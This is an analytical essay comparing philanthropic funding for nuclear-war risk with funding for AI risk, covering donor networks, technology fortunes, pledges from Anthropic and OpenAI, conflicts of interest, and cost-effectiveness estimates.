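The funders also seem to have found many proposals vague. They said they would use what they learned from the first round to improve the second. In Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Second Call for Proposals* (2026), they asked applicants to name the people they wanted to influence, explain how they would reach them, and describe what those people would do differently. They also warned that they did not usually favour general awareness campaigns, meetings with no measurable purpose, or academic publications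 with no plan for their use. They would have had less reason to list these familiar weaknesses of policy research if nearly every promising proposal had been ready for a grant.

Even so, weak proposals can't explain the whole gap. If only a quarter of the promising work deserved support, it would still have needed $17 million, about three times what the funders awarded in the first round and more than the consortium's entire two-year budget.

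The second call suggests the funders also think bigger projects could use more money. They raised the maximum grant to $1 million and allowed large projects to run for three years instead of two. But less than $5 million of the original commitment remained after the first round, enough for only a handful of grants at the new maximum unless members added substantially to it.

Nuclear risk work is therefore limited more by money than by ideas at the moment, though a shortage of ideas would become a problem if funding grew quickly. A new donor with $20 million a year could probably find enough good projects, but one with $500 million a year, the size of AI risk philanthropy in 2025, would first have to spend years training people and starting organisations. AI funders have been doing that for a decade, which helps explain why they can now make large grants.

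### How far networks matter

In a 2023 question-and-answer session, Christian Ruhl, then a researcher at Founders Pledge, said nuclear philanthropy was in a "sorry" state. He estimated that private donors gave the whole field less than half the $100 million cost of making the film *Oppenheimer*. A single wealthy donor could have doubled that amount, but none had.

Ruhl didn't think public money filled the gap. Several American military programmes help fund work outside government, the national laboratories study nuclear issues with government money, and defence contractors fund think tanks. He thought the officials involved were following the incentives of their institutions, not taking part in a conspiracy of warmongers. In his view, they produce muddled work that mostly supports existing weapons programmes and conventional opinion. Foundations can question that opinion and plan beyond the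 next election.

He also complained that the large nuclear funders had fairly similar worldviews. If every funder dislikes an idea for the same reason, its supporters have no one else to ask for money, and an important subject can be neglected even within a neglected field. Critics make much the same complaint about AI safety. But nuclear philanthropy also had a narrow circle of donors, and it shrank, so such a circle can't be the whole reason that AI receives more money.

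The consortium might help with this or make it worse. Each member can fund a project that the others reject, as Carnegie did with a $450,000 simulation of nuclear crises. But matching money favors proposals that funders agree on, and eleven of the twelve projects had more than one backer. A strange but valuable idea might have done better if the foundations had worked separately.

Ruhl said he would not argue that nuclear security should get more funding than biosecurity or work on risks from transformative technologies, even though he was trying to raise money for nuclear work. Benjamin Todd took a similar position when he appealed for money for Longview's nuclear programme.

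The donor-network explanation can account for this agreement, since people who share friends, advisers and a way of comparing causes are likely to rank causes similarly. But the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, who had much weaker ties to effective altruism, also favoured AI when dividing an extra $10,000, though not when told to ignore existing spending. So people outside the network could prefer AI too, at least while it was receiving less money.

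The network's largest effect is on the amount of AI funding. Coefficient Giving, Longview and the Survival and Flourishing Fund supplied nearly nine tenths of the lower 2025 total for AI risk. Without them, AI risk would have received about $60 million that year. Nuclear work would have lost perhaps a few million dollars, and the gap would have shrunk from more than $470 million to about $30 million. This calculation is rough, because other donors might have given more if these three had not, and people such as Moskovitz and Tallinn might have funded AI risk work without effective altruism.

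The network explains much less about why nuclear philanthropy is small. The foundations that left the field had their own reasons, and effective altruist donors have since added money to it. Those donors haven't added more partly because they prefer AI, but that preference doesn't explain why hundreds of other large foundations give nothing to nuclear work.

Relying on a small network of donors is also riskier for nuclear work. FTX's bankruptcy hurt both fields. AI safety still had funding from Open Philanthropy, but Longview's nuclear programme lost most of its planned budget.

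## Wealth from technology and AI companies

Most of the large donors to AI risk made their money in technology, including Dustin Moskovitz at Facebook, Jaan Tallinn at Skype and Sam Bankman-Fried in cryptocurrency. This may be enough to explain why AI risk attracts more philanthropic money than nuclear risk. The software industry produced a new generation of billionaires, who may have given to the danger they knew best. If so, technology donors should have avoided funding nuclear work, and grants for AI risk should rise and fall with technology fortunes.

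### Technology money in the nuclear field

The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation's endowment came from Hewlett-Packard, one of Silicon Valley's oldest companies. Between 2008 and 2014, its Nuclear Security Initiative made 128 grants worth $24.7 million, about $3.5 million a year, according to ORS Impact's *The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation's Nuclear Security Initiative* (2015).

Hewlett began funding nuclear work because it saw an opportunity. In 2007 Henry Kissinger and three other senior statesmen had called for a world free of nuclear weapons, and the following year Barack Obama, who had taken up the issue as a senator, won the presidency. More than half of the money went to five organisations, including Ploughshares, which used its grants to coordinate the campaign for New START in 2010. ORS Impact thought that Hewlett's grantees had directly helped secure the treaty, though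 it didn't give Hewlett sole credit. Hewlett also built up nuclear expertise in Turkey and Brazil, and supported work on a code of conduct for companies that sell reactors.

The Hewlett Foundation always meant its nuclear initiative to be temporary, though it hadn't set an end date. Other nuclear funders knew less about the plan. They told the evaluators that the exit was abrupt and opaque, and that they felt blindsided after years of close cooperation. As it left, Hewlett helped them set up a joint venture to bring new people and ideas into the field. According to the foundation's *Ploughshares Fund* grant page, the venture's founders all thought nuclear security needed significant revitalisation.

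Hewlett had set more than 100 policy targets, some of which would probably take decades to reach. The evaluators thought these targets had hidden a good deal of progress. MacArthur adopted an even more ambitious goal a year later and had the same problem.

The Hewlett Foundation, whose money came from technology, turned from nuclear security to cybersecurity rather than to AI risk. In November 2014 it gave $45 million to three universities for research on cybersecurity policy, nearly twice what it had spent on nuclear security in seven years.

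Jeff Skoll, the first president of eBay, started the Skoll Global Threats Fund in 2009 with $100 million. The money covered work on nuclear weapons, climate change, pandemics, water shortages and conflict in the Middle East. Skoll closed the fund in 2017, and its pandemic team carried on as a separate organisation. Because the closure affected all five programmes, it is weak evidence of what Skoll thought about nuclear work in particular.

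These cases show that technology money can pay for nuclear work, but they are weaker evidence of what today's founders want. William Hewlett died in 2001, so trustees and professional staff ran the nuclear initiative, much as they would at a foundation funded by a steel or insurance fortune.

Technology fortunes don't reliably lead to AI risk grants, even when their owners or trustees are interested in AI. The Omidyar Network's money comes from eBay's founder, and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation's comes from a co-founder of Hewlett-Packard. Both now give to AI through Humanity AI, the $500 million coalition that MacArthur joined, but AI catastrophe is not among the coalition's priorities.

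### The fortune that vanished in 2022

Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, launched its Future Fund in February 2022. The fund aimed to give away at least $100 million that year and perhaps as much as $1 billion. By September it had committed about $160 million across all its causes, including about $32 million, a fifth of the total, for AI safety. On 10 November the fund's staff resigned, warning that it probably couldn't honour many of its promises. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day.

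The bankruptcy lawyers also tried to recover money that charities had already received. Effective Ventures, which then housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, agreed to return about $27 million. Dina (2026) recalls in *Tech IPOs could deliver tens of billions to effective-altruist philanthropy* that Bankman-Fried's conviction for fraud nearly discredited the movement.

FTX's collapse is the nearest thing to an experiment on the wealth explanation. A fortune disappeared for reasons that had nothing to do with AI, and nobody who worried about AI had cause to worry less. In the short run, money did become scarce. But the two largest AI funders gave $76 million in 2023, more than twice what the Future Fund had given to AI safety, and recorded funding grew again in 2024. (Nobody has a full total for 2022, so the field may have shrunk briefly.)

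AI safety funding recovered because another billionaire was already concerned about AI risk, whereas nuclear work had no such backer. ChatGPT's release just after the bankruptcy makes the two fields harder to compare, because it gave donors a new reason to fund AI work.

The surviving fortune, that of Moskovitz and Tuna, also shrank in 2022, when shares in Facebook's parent company, Meta, lost nearly two thirds of their value. The shares then nearly tripled in 2023. AI risk funding grew fastest after that recovery, as the wealth explanation predicts if giving follows share prices with a delay. But the timing could have another explanation. Moskovitz and Tuna plan to give away most of their fortune while they are alive, so their grants in a given year need not depend on that year's share price.

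### Pledges from Anthropic and OpenAI

AI companies are now producing charitable fortunes. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 at a record valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). Its seven founders have pledged 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price.

Anthropic has separately committed 5% of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholders' approval (*Investing in the public benefit*, 2026). The board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by half above a set baseline. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, the initial 5% is worth $75 billion.

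Anthropic also matches its staff's donations of shares. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that early employees could get three matching shares from the company for every one they gave. About half of the staff take part in matching. Anthropic estimates that all these commitments total roughly a fifth of its shares, according to eNCA's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026). That would be about $300 billion, leaving roughly $110 billion for staff donations and the company's matching.

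The OpenAI Foundation owns about 26% of OpenAI. The stake was worth around $130 billion when OpenAI restructured in 2025, more than the Gates Foundation's endowment.

Very little of this wealth has reached a charity, and even less has gone to AI risk.

| Source | Pledged or held | Paid so far | Reserved for AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | About $75B in shares | No grants reported | Nothing specified |
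| Anthropic's founders | $112B in shares | No total published | Nothing specified |
| Anthropic's staff | No total published | Most can't sell or give the bulk of their shares until spring 2027 | Each donor chooses |
| OpenAI Foundation | About $130B stake | Nearly $200M by late September 2026 | Part of $130M or more for "AI resilience" |

Anthropic's fund may do little for AI safety. The company says it will keep safety research in-house because that work has commercial value as well as public benefit. Its main example of how the fund could be used is helping workers whose jobs AI disrupts. It also mentions large donations to traditional nonprofits, which may or may not include safety groups.

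The founders may be more interested, since several have long-standing ties to effective altruism. But the movement also supports global health and animal welfare, and the founders' pledge doesn't name a cause. One of the first gifts may go to "Trump Accounts", a savings programme for children. The American treasury secretary said that at least one founder would soon donate to it.

The OpenAI Foundation has approved more money than it has paid out. Manifund cites press reports that the foundation had announced $815 million of commitments across all its programmes by late September. The foundation said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million for AI resilience, but it still hadn't published a list of those grants by 1 November. Even if all $130 million went to AI risk, it would be about 0.1% of the foundation's stake.

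### Projections of future giving

Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, which he says is four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, notes that the figure comes from a model and depends on both Anthropic and OpenAI listing their shares. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe published an estimate of at least $37 billion in May. The two estimates are close, so they may rest on similar assumptions.

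Four percent of $40 billion would match all the private AI risk funding expected in 2026, and 0.1% would more than double philanthropic funding for nuclear risk. With sums this large, small differences in donors' priorities matter more than the total.

*AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026) estimates how much philanthropic money would reach AI safety, narrowly defined. Its model starts with donors' assets, then accounts for when they can sell, how fast they give and which causes they choose. In the central scenario, annual funding rises from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028 and stays there. But the field could spend only $0.92 billion of it well in the first year. About $20 billion would accumulate unspent by 2032, while organisations hired and trained enough people to use it.

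Chuzeville calls this a scenario, not a forecast, and its details are rough. The model's figure for 2027 is less than half of what Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit in 2026. The model also puts the founders' pool at $78 billion, well below the value of their pledge at the listing price. The projection is more useful for showing how few donors the money depends on, since all of it comes from the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's seven founders.

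### What 1% of Anthropic's fund could buy

One per cent of the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund is worth $750 million at the listing price. The table shows that sum divided by each of several annual budgets.

| Annual budget | How long $750 million would last |
|---|---|
| $5M, the gap Toma expected after MacArthur's exit | 150 years |
| $35M, a rough estimate of nuclear giving in 2025 | 21 years |
| $47M, average nuclear giving, 2014–2020 | 16 years |
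| $83.7M, nuclear giving at its 2018 peak | 9 years |
| $508M, AI risk giving in 2025 | 18 months |
| $1.6B, AI risk giving expected in 2026 | Under six months |

A donor could also invest the $750 million and spend 5% of it, or $37.5 million, each year. That would be enough to double the nuclear field's funding for as long as investment returns covered the spending.

These figures assume that the fund could sell its shares at a company valuation of $1.5 trillion. If the share price fell by half, so would every number in the right-hand column. The nuclear field would also need time to find good uses for so much money. Still, the sum is 0.05% of one company's value. Nuclear philanthropy is small because hardly anyone with a large fortune has chosen to fund it, and one moderately enthusiastic Anthropic founder could make it much larger.

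Nuclear groups may struggle to find such a founder. The fundraising consultant Laura McGarry told eNCA that the charities best placed to benefit already know the newly wealthy, and that charities that first approach them after the payday risk looking transactional. AI safety organisations have known many of these people for a decade. Coefficient Giving is also expanding the team that advises other major donors, so some of the new wealth will probably pass through the existing network.

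### More wealth, familiarity or financial interest

Technology wealth could favour AI in several ways, and they predict different things.

The simplest explanation is that donors have more to give. This should increase funding for everything they already support, and it has. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, to $1 billion, partly because it expected much more money for such work in future. Extra wealth also enlarged Coefficient's AI budget, since it had chosen to fund AI work in 2016, but it did not increase nuclear funding because Coefficient had no nuclear programme.

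Familiarity with the technology may better explain why these donors choose AI risk. Someone who has built software can judge whether an AI system's progress is impressive, and probably knows people in the AI laboratories. If familiarity matters, technology donors outside effective altruism should also fund AI risk, and some do. Elon Musk and Vitalik Buterin made early gifts, and in September 2026 the German technology investor Jan Beckers committed €50 million over three to seven years.

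But familiarity with AI often makes people enthusiastic rather than worried. Schmidt Sciences gave $10 million to AI safety in 2025, while its wider AI programme focuses more on useful applications and faster progress, according to Manifund. The foundation of Jed McCaleb, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur, once announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but it seems never to have carried out the plan. The technology donors who give the most to work on AI risk are still those with ties to effective altruism or the rationalists.

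Nuclear philanthropy had insiders, such as Owen Chamberlain at Ploughshares and Jerome Wiesner at MacArthur, but neither had made a fortune from the bomb, so they had to persuade wealthy people to give. In AI, many insiders are becoming extremely rich from the technology that creates the risk. This is probably the biggest difference between the two fields' funding prospects. It will matter more in the future than it has so far, because most AI risk grants up to 2025 came from fortunes that began outside AI.

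The remaining explanation is financial interest, since a donor who owns part of an AI company might gain if people thought AI was powerful enough to be dangerous, or if safety rules burdened smaller rivals. The timing fits this explanation poorly, because Open Philanthropy made AI a major priority five years before Anthropic existed, and Tallinn's interest goes back further. An investor who only wanted a higher share price would also be unlikely to fund what Tallinn funds, which includes speed limits on AI development, stricter liability laws and off-switches.

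Public companies can also have an interest in making AI sound less dangerous. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complained that the document Anthropic prepared for investors mentioned existential risk only briefly and made the danger sound much smaller than the company's founders have said it is. Lawyers write such documents cautiously, so the documents are an imperfect guide to what anyone believes, but they are a reason to doubt that owning AI shares always leads people to emphasize the risk of catastrophe.

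### Conflicts of interest

Donors' financial interest in AI can be a problem now even if it doesn't explain why they chose the cause. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. Tallinn and the nonprofit now called Macroscopic both invested in 2021, and Bankman-Fried and his colleagues led a $580 million investment the next year. Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Macroscopic supplied about four fifths of the lower 2025 total for AI risk. Most of the field's money therefore came from donors who had also invested in Anthropic, one of the companies the field is supposed to scrutinise.

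Open Philanthropy also has close personal ties to Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy into AI, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company in 2025.

Critics draw opposite conclusions from this. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to get regulations that would suit it. Others worry that safety groups will go easy on Anthropic, or avoid proposals that would hurt it, because their funders and perhaps their next employers have a stake in its success. Many people in the field think the second worry is more serious. It is also harder to check, because funders don't publish the grants they decided not to make.

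Pollard reports that, according to a spokesperson for Moskovitz and Tuna, the couple moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit from it personally. In October 2026 Coefficient Giving announced that by default it would donate the shares from its own investments in AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation. Manifund says this is meant to keep Coefficient Giving's policy grants independent of any financial interest. Coefficient Giving expects to make several such investments.

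Moving the Anthropic shares to a nonprofit removes the most obvious motive, personal enrichment. But if the couple influence how the nonprofit spends the money, a higher share price still gives them more to give away. They haven't disclosed which nonprofit holds the stake, so outsiders can't tell what it will fund. Donating the shares to a malaria charity would resolve the conflict more fully, because the charity has no role in AI policy and the donors would lose control of the proceeds.

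The Astralis Foundation, which funds AI safety in Europe and Asia, takes no money from major AI companies or their employees, and pools gifts from more than a dozen donors so that none dominates. It planned to raise about $100 million in 2026, which suggests that a funder can be fairly independent of the AI companies without being tiny. Much of the field is moving away from this kind of independence. Moskovitz, the largest donor, paid for nearly half of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round in 2026, so even a fund that offers a second opinion on grants now relies partly on his money.

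The AI companies' own philanthropy raises a different problem of control. American law requires private foundations to spend part of their assets every year and make their tax filings public. Anthropic's fund is instead a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns. The nonprofit scholar Sarah Wolfolds told eNCA that this keeps decisions inside the company and makes transparency voluntary. Anthropic says the structure lets it combine different kinds of giving. It has promised to report on the fund's activities and not to use its shares for lobbying or political donations.

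Anthropic also has a trust that can elect a majority of its board. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the trustees as financially disinterested, though the founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. This arrangement is a safeguard on the company's behavior, but it does not make a safety group independent if the group relies on the founders' donations.

Some critics see all of this as typical of large-scale giving. *Gilded Giving 2026* (Collins, DeVaan and colleagues, 2026) argues that philanthropy has become a way for very rich Americans to defend their wealth and status, with taxpayers covering up to 73 cents of each dollar they give. If that is right, it applies to Andrew Carnegie's steel fortune as much as to AI shares, so it can't explain why one danger gets more money than another. Nuclear policy also has conflicts of interest, since defence contractors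 fund some of its think tanks, but its main private donors don't own the weapons.

### Grants that depend on AI share prices

Stan argues that independent scrutiny of advanced AI is coming to depend on the value investors place on AI companies. Redwood Research, which helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, relies on funding from Coefficient Giving, and the next wave of donors will hold mostly AI shares. A crash in AI share prices could leave the groups that scrutinize AI short of money.

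This dependence is arguably useful. If AI progress stalls, AI shares will probably fall, but the danger will also be less urgent. If AI becomes far more powerful, the shares should rise, giving donors more to spend when the work matters most. Effective altruists call this "mission hedging", which means holding investments that pay off when a cause needs the most money.

The hedge works only while share prices and the danger from AI move together. FTX's collapse had nothing to do with AI, and Meta's shares fell by nearly two thirds in a year when AI was advancing quickly. Cheap models that anyone can download could also wipe out the leading companies' profits while making dangerous capabilities more widespread. AI safety groups would then lose donors as their work became more urgent. An organisation that expects this can keep larger reserves or look for donors whose money comes from elsewhere,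 though such donors are hard to find when three funders supply most of the field's money.

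## Whether the divergence is a bias

Much of the money for AI risk comes from a small circle of technology donors, several of whom have invested in AI companies. This may explain why they favour AI, but it doesn't settle whether they should. A donor could fund some of the most useful work in the world just because a friend kept talking about AI safety, or choose the wrong cause after weighing them all carefully.

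### Two meanings of bias

Donors could be biased in two senses. They could depart from their own stated standards, which we can check by comparing what they say they look for with what they fund. They could also divide their money in a way that an impartial, well-informed donor would reject. Checking that requires an estimate of how much good money does in each field, whatever the donors' motives. A foundation whose charter restricts it to AI would meet its own standards by funding AI, even if its money would do more good elsewhere.

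Coefficient Giving says it compares causes, so it is the most important donor to judge by its own standards. It passed over nuclear weapons in 2014 mainly because the field was crowded. By that reasoning, it should have looked again once MacArthur had left the field and AI had become crowded, but the only nuclear review on its website is from 2015. That is a lapse, though perhaps a minor one, since by 2016 its case for AI depended more on how bad the worst outcome could be.

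Other donors' reasons are often too brief to test. The analyst Vasco Grilo counted about $15.3 million that grantmakers aligned with effective altruism had directed to work on nuclear risk by early 2024. His total excludes one Longview fund whose size wasn't public. Of the 31 public explanations for these grants, 26 were no longer than a paragraph, including 12 that were no longer than a sentence.

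It is harder to say what an impartial donor would do, partly because nobody chose the overall split, which results from decisions by hundreds of donors. The split could be badly lopsided even if each donor acted reasonably.

### What the next dollar buys

Money is well divided between two fields when the last dollar does equal good in each. If the next dollar would do more good in nuclear work, donors should move money there until that stops being true. Knowing which risk is bigger isn't enough, because most of the useful projects on the bigger risk may already be funded.

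The calculation needs a probability, a measure of harm, existing spending and some assumption about how quickly returns diminish. Suppose that every doubling of a field's spending removes 1% of its risk. The 1% is invented, but the comparison doesn't depend on it as long as it is the same for both fields. The good done by an extra dollar is then proportional to:

probability × harm ÷ existing spending

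The superforecasters' 2022 forecasts up to 2100 imply about 44 million expected deaths from AI and 37 million from nuclear weapons, if a catastrophe short of extinction kills 10% of the world's eight billion people. Private donors expect to give about $1.6 billion to AI risk in 2026, while nuclear risk gets roughly $35 million. On these figures, an extra $1 million a year until 2100 would avert about 15,000 expected deaths if spent on nuclear risk and about 400 if spent on AI risk, a 38-fold difference.

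Counting government money changes this greatly. If the world already spends $1 billion a year on preventing nuclear war, the low end of the usual guesses, the same extra $1 million for nuclear work averts about 540 deaths, or 54 if the world spends $10 billion.

The table shows where the next dollar does more good, and by how much.

| Measure | Nuclear spending of $35M (private only) | Nuclear spending of $1B | Nuclear spending of $10B |
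|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of extinction | Nuclear, 9 times | AI, 3 times | AI, 32 times |
| Expected deaths, if lesser catastrophes kill 10% | Nuclear, 38 times | Nuclear, 1.3 times | AI, 7 times |
| Expected deaths, if they kill 25% | Nuclear, 59 times | Nuclear, 2 times | AI, 5 times |

Using the middle column's figures, a donor who cares about extinction should choose AI, and one who counts expected deaths should choose nuclear work. But the choice of spending figure matters much more than the choice between extinction and deaths. Going from $35 million to $10 billion changes the answer by a factor of almost 300, while going from extinction to deaths changes it by a factor of less than seven.

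The two columns that include government money slightly favor AI work, because they leave out what governments and AI companies spend on AI safety. If counting that spending doubled the AI total, AI work's advantage would halve. The forecasts probably understate the case for AI work, because superforecasters underestimated AI progress. With the tournament's expert forecasts, AI work would look about twice as good on expected deaths in the middle column, assuming lesser catastrophes kill 10%.

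Nobody knows the right figure for government spending either. Christian Ruhl of Founders Pledge thought the $1 billion to $10 billion range probably included reactor safety and perhaps the upkeep of weapons, which have little to do with preventing nuclear war. He pointed out that the US State Department's arms control bureau had a budget of only $31.2 million in 2013. Grilo replied that securing nuclear material and stopping more countries from getting nuclear weapons also make war less likely. Grilo is right about that, but Ruhl's examples suggest the true figure is nearer the bottom of the range.

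The right figure also depends on the grant, and the private column is the better guide to work that governments won't fund.

### How Vasco Grilo's answer changed

Grilo's own calculations show how much the answer can vary. In early 2024, while working as a contractor for a nonprofit that prepares for global food disasters, he compared the annual risk of extinction per dollar of existing spending in the two fields. He calculated that the figure for AI was 60 million times the figure for nuclear risk.

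He built his nuclear estimate from three numbers:

- a 1.31% chance each year that someone uses a nuclear weapon in war, taken from the forecasting site Metaculus
- a 4.22% chance that such a war produces enough smoke to leave the world short of food
- a one in a million chance that the shortage ends in human extinction

Multiplying these gives about 5.5 in ten billion. Grilo then took the geometric mean (the square root of the product) of this number and a far lower one based on death tolls in past wars, which gave about six in a trillion. He estimated the AI risk at 1 in 100,000 a year, or 1.7 million times as high. He also put spending on nuclear risk at $4.04 billion and on AI risk at $114 million, a ratio of 35, and multiplied the two ratios.

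His AI estimate comes to about 0.03% over 28 years, the same as the superforecasters' median for extinction from AI by 2050. His nuclear estimate is 600,000 times lower than theirs, so it accounts for nearly all of the ratio.

Two of Grilo's choices lower his estimate. The one in a million is roughly the chance that a typical mammal species, which lasts about a million years, dies out in an ordinary year. One reader objected that a year of worldwide hunger isn't ordinary. Grilo answered that people are normally much safer than other mammals, and that hunger would only raise their risk to the average. That seems too optimistic. Luke Oman, who co-wrote an influential paper on nuclear winter, guessed that the risk from a severe one would be between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000, though he was considering a darker winter than Grilo's.

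Averaging with past wars then lowered the estimate by another factor of 93, although none of those wars involved large nuclear arsenals. For his AI estimate, by contrast, Grilo started from the one-in-a-million figure for mammals and raised it tenfold for reasons specific to the technology.

If we use Oman's range and drop the averaging, AI's lead falls from 60 million to between 6,000 and 65,000. That is still overwhelming for anyone who cares only about direct extinction.

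Grilo then came to doubt that extinction was the right thing to measure. He argued in *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?* (2024) that preventing extinction has astronomical value only if it makes an astronomically good future more likely. It might instead lead mostly to futures only slightly better than those in which people die out. He preferred to measure expected deaths per dollar, and by that measure he found it unclear whether AI was more pressing than nuclear war.

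With his original inputs, if the food shortage kills 10% of humanity, nuclear famine causes about 440,000 expected deaths a year, or 110 for every $1 million of existing spending. Extinction from AI causes 80,000 expected deaths a year, or 700 for every $1 million spent in 2023. AI's lead shrinks from a factor of 60 million to a factor of about six. If spending on AI risk reaches the $1.6 billion expected for 2026, the AI figure falls to 50, below the 110 for nuclear famine.

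This version leaves out AI disasters that kill only some people, and including them would favour AI. It also leaves out famines in which enough food exists but doesn't reach the hungry. Grilo expects that to be the main problem after most nuclear wars, so his inputs probably understate nuclear deaths too.

### The case for more nuclear money

Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Nuclear Risk*, a 2023 guide for donors by Ruhl, makes the fullest argument that nuclear work is underfunded. Part of the argument is that the field is tiny. Founders Pledge points out that the chief executives of Lockheed Martin, Boeing and Raytheon were together paid twice as much in 2021 as private donors give the field in a year, so one rich person could easily double its budget.

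Doubling a field's funding may not be worthwhile even if it would take little money. Grilo noted that if governments really spend $4 billion a year, losing every private nuclear grant would cut total spending by about 1%. But the grants pay for work that government money mostly doesn't, including lobbying and proposals that no government wants to be the first to make.

The loss of expertise is a more urgent worry. People who have spent decades learning the subject can't find jobs in it, and a new donor in 2030 couldn't quickly replace them. The evaluation of MacArthur's closing grants found that the newest arrivals were often the first to leave, which gives little reason to think a shake-out would clear out tired ideas, as some people in the field thought it might.

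Ruhl also argues that small grants can redirect large public budgets. He estimates that foundations spent at most $10 million on the work that led to the Cooperative Threat Reduction Program, that the American government later spent over $5 billion on it, and that the foundations deserve perhaps 10% of the credit. Each philanthropic dollar would then account for $50 of government spending, and each $1 million in philanthropic money for about 75 destroyed warheads.

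The arithmetic is fine, but he chose the example because it succeeded. MacArthur and Carnegie have together given well over $600 million to nuclear work. If we divide the same $500 million of credit by all of that money, the multiplier falls from 50 to less than one. The foundations surely had other successes, so the true figure is higher, but a donor making a new grant shouldn't expect anything like 50.

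### Limiting a war after the first bomb

The guide's most distinctive argument is about what happens after someone uses a nuclear weapon. Ruhl calls work on this period "right of boom" because the period falls to the right of the explosion on a timeline. The work includes hotlines that function during a war, plans for ending the war, research on how to stop a small nuclear exchange from growing, and ways to feed survivors.

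He starts from the difference between small and large nuclear wars. The bomb dropped on Hiroshima killed 70,000 to 140,000 people. If deaths rose in proportion to the number of bombs, a hundred such weapons would kill 7 to 14 million. But one study of a war between India and Pakistan on that scale estimated 27 million direct deaths and more than 250 million from famine. If that is even half right, most of the harm comes from wars that escalate, so containing a war may be worth as much as preventing one.

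Few donors pay for work on what happens after first use. Ruhl searched a database of nuclear grants and found that at most one dollar in thirty went to such work, even when he counted doubtful cases. James Acton, who co-directs the Carnegie Endowment's nuclear policy programme, told Ruhl he would be surprised if the share were that high. Acton thought people on the left avoided the subject because it might justify new weapons, and people on the right avoided it because they would look like Dr. Strangelove. Governments haven't necessarily filled the gap. In the 1970s the strategist Herman Kahn told a Pentagon audience that two of his junior staff had spent a couple of days thinking about how to end a nuclear war, which was more thought than the whole Department of Defense had given it.

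One objection is that the first step of the argument may be exaggerated. Grilo pointed out that, in the famine study, the number of people without food rises roughly in proportion to the amount of smoke. A war ten times as large would then be about ten times as bad, not disproportionately worse, and containing a war would still save a great many lives.

Others think donors should prioritize preventing any nuclear war over preventing or preparing for the worst cases, as *A case against focusing on tail-end nuclear war risks* argues. A related fear is that plans to limit a war would make leaders more willing to start one. Ruhl accepts that this could happen and wants researchers to study it, but he replies that wars can also start by accident, and that an attacker facing a well-prepared country would be less sure of the result.

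Grilo also questioned whether the work is so neglected, because governments would spend perhaps $1 trillion after a first strike. With a 0.1% chance of such a war each year, that is $1 billion of expected annual spending. Ruhl's answer is more persuasive here. A nuclear war could escalate faster than any funder can act, financial markets and donors' fortunes might collapse, and two governments can't easily install a hotline during a missile exchange.

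The argument is weakest on whether the projects it recommends would work. Nobody has ever tried to contain a nuclear war, and Ruhl recommends neglected projects largely because he can't tell which ones are effective. That is a good reason to spend a few million dollars finding out, but not to spend $500 million. He suggests $1 million to $10 million a year for research on deterrence among the United States, Russia and China, and estimates that a second unofficial dialogue between American and Chinese nuclear experts would cost about $250,000 a year.

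### The case that the gap is justified

A donor can defend the gap by pointing to the worst outcome. Nuclear war would almost certainly leave survivors, whereas a hostile or uncontrolled AI might not, and might also prevent any recovery. On this view, only the top row of the table matters, and AI leads in that row once government spending is included.

The researcher Carl Shulman agrees that donors concerned with extinction should favour AI, and has said he would give less than 1% as much to nuclear risk as to AI. But he thinks Grilo's numbers greatly understate the long-term harm of a nuclear war. A war that wrecked the NATO countries and Russia could release hidden stocks of biological weapons, or leave a dictatorship to build the most powerful AI. Grilo doubted that such a chain of events was likely enough to matter much. Nobody has a good estimate of how likely it is, but if Shulman is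 right, some nuclear grants also reduce the risk from AI.

Uncertainty about which nuclear policies work is another reason for funders to hold back. Ruhl acknowledges that experts can't say whether many of these policies help or harm. Even complete disarmament might backfire if states replaced their warheads with engineered diseases, which could escape from a laboratory and spread worldwide. But AI safety researchers also disagree about which of their projects help, and nobody has yet had to control a system far more capable than people.

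Timing favours AI more clearly. If very powerful systems arrive within a few years, an AI safety grant in 2026 may do far more good than the same grant in 2036, while nuclear weapons will probably still need attention then. The table doesn't reflect this because it treats all the years to 2100 alike. But the next nuclear crisis could come while donors are focused on AI, and the nuclear field will be less useful in that crisis if it loses its experts now.

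Together, these arguments justify giving much more to AI risk than to nuclear risk, but they don't clearly justify the present ratio of more than 40 to one in private money. Moving $32 million from AI to nuclear work would cut AI funding by 2% and nearly double nuclear philanthropy. If we count only private money and assume equal tractability, this move would be a mistake only if AI risk were at least about 32 times as important as nuclear risk. Most of the forecasts put it at between one and six times as important. Counting all government money could reverse this result, but a careful donor would choose the nuclear projects that governments don't fund.

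The same reasoning does not support equal funding. On the extinction measure, private nuclear giving would have to reach about $310 million before the next dollar did equal good in both fields. The nuclear consortium had about $68 million of promising proposals in its first round, so the field would run out of good projects long before giving reached that level.

### MacArthur's test applied to AI safety

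MacArthur stopped funding nuclear work after evaluators found no clear path to the program's goals. AI safety would probably also fail that standard if donors applied it.

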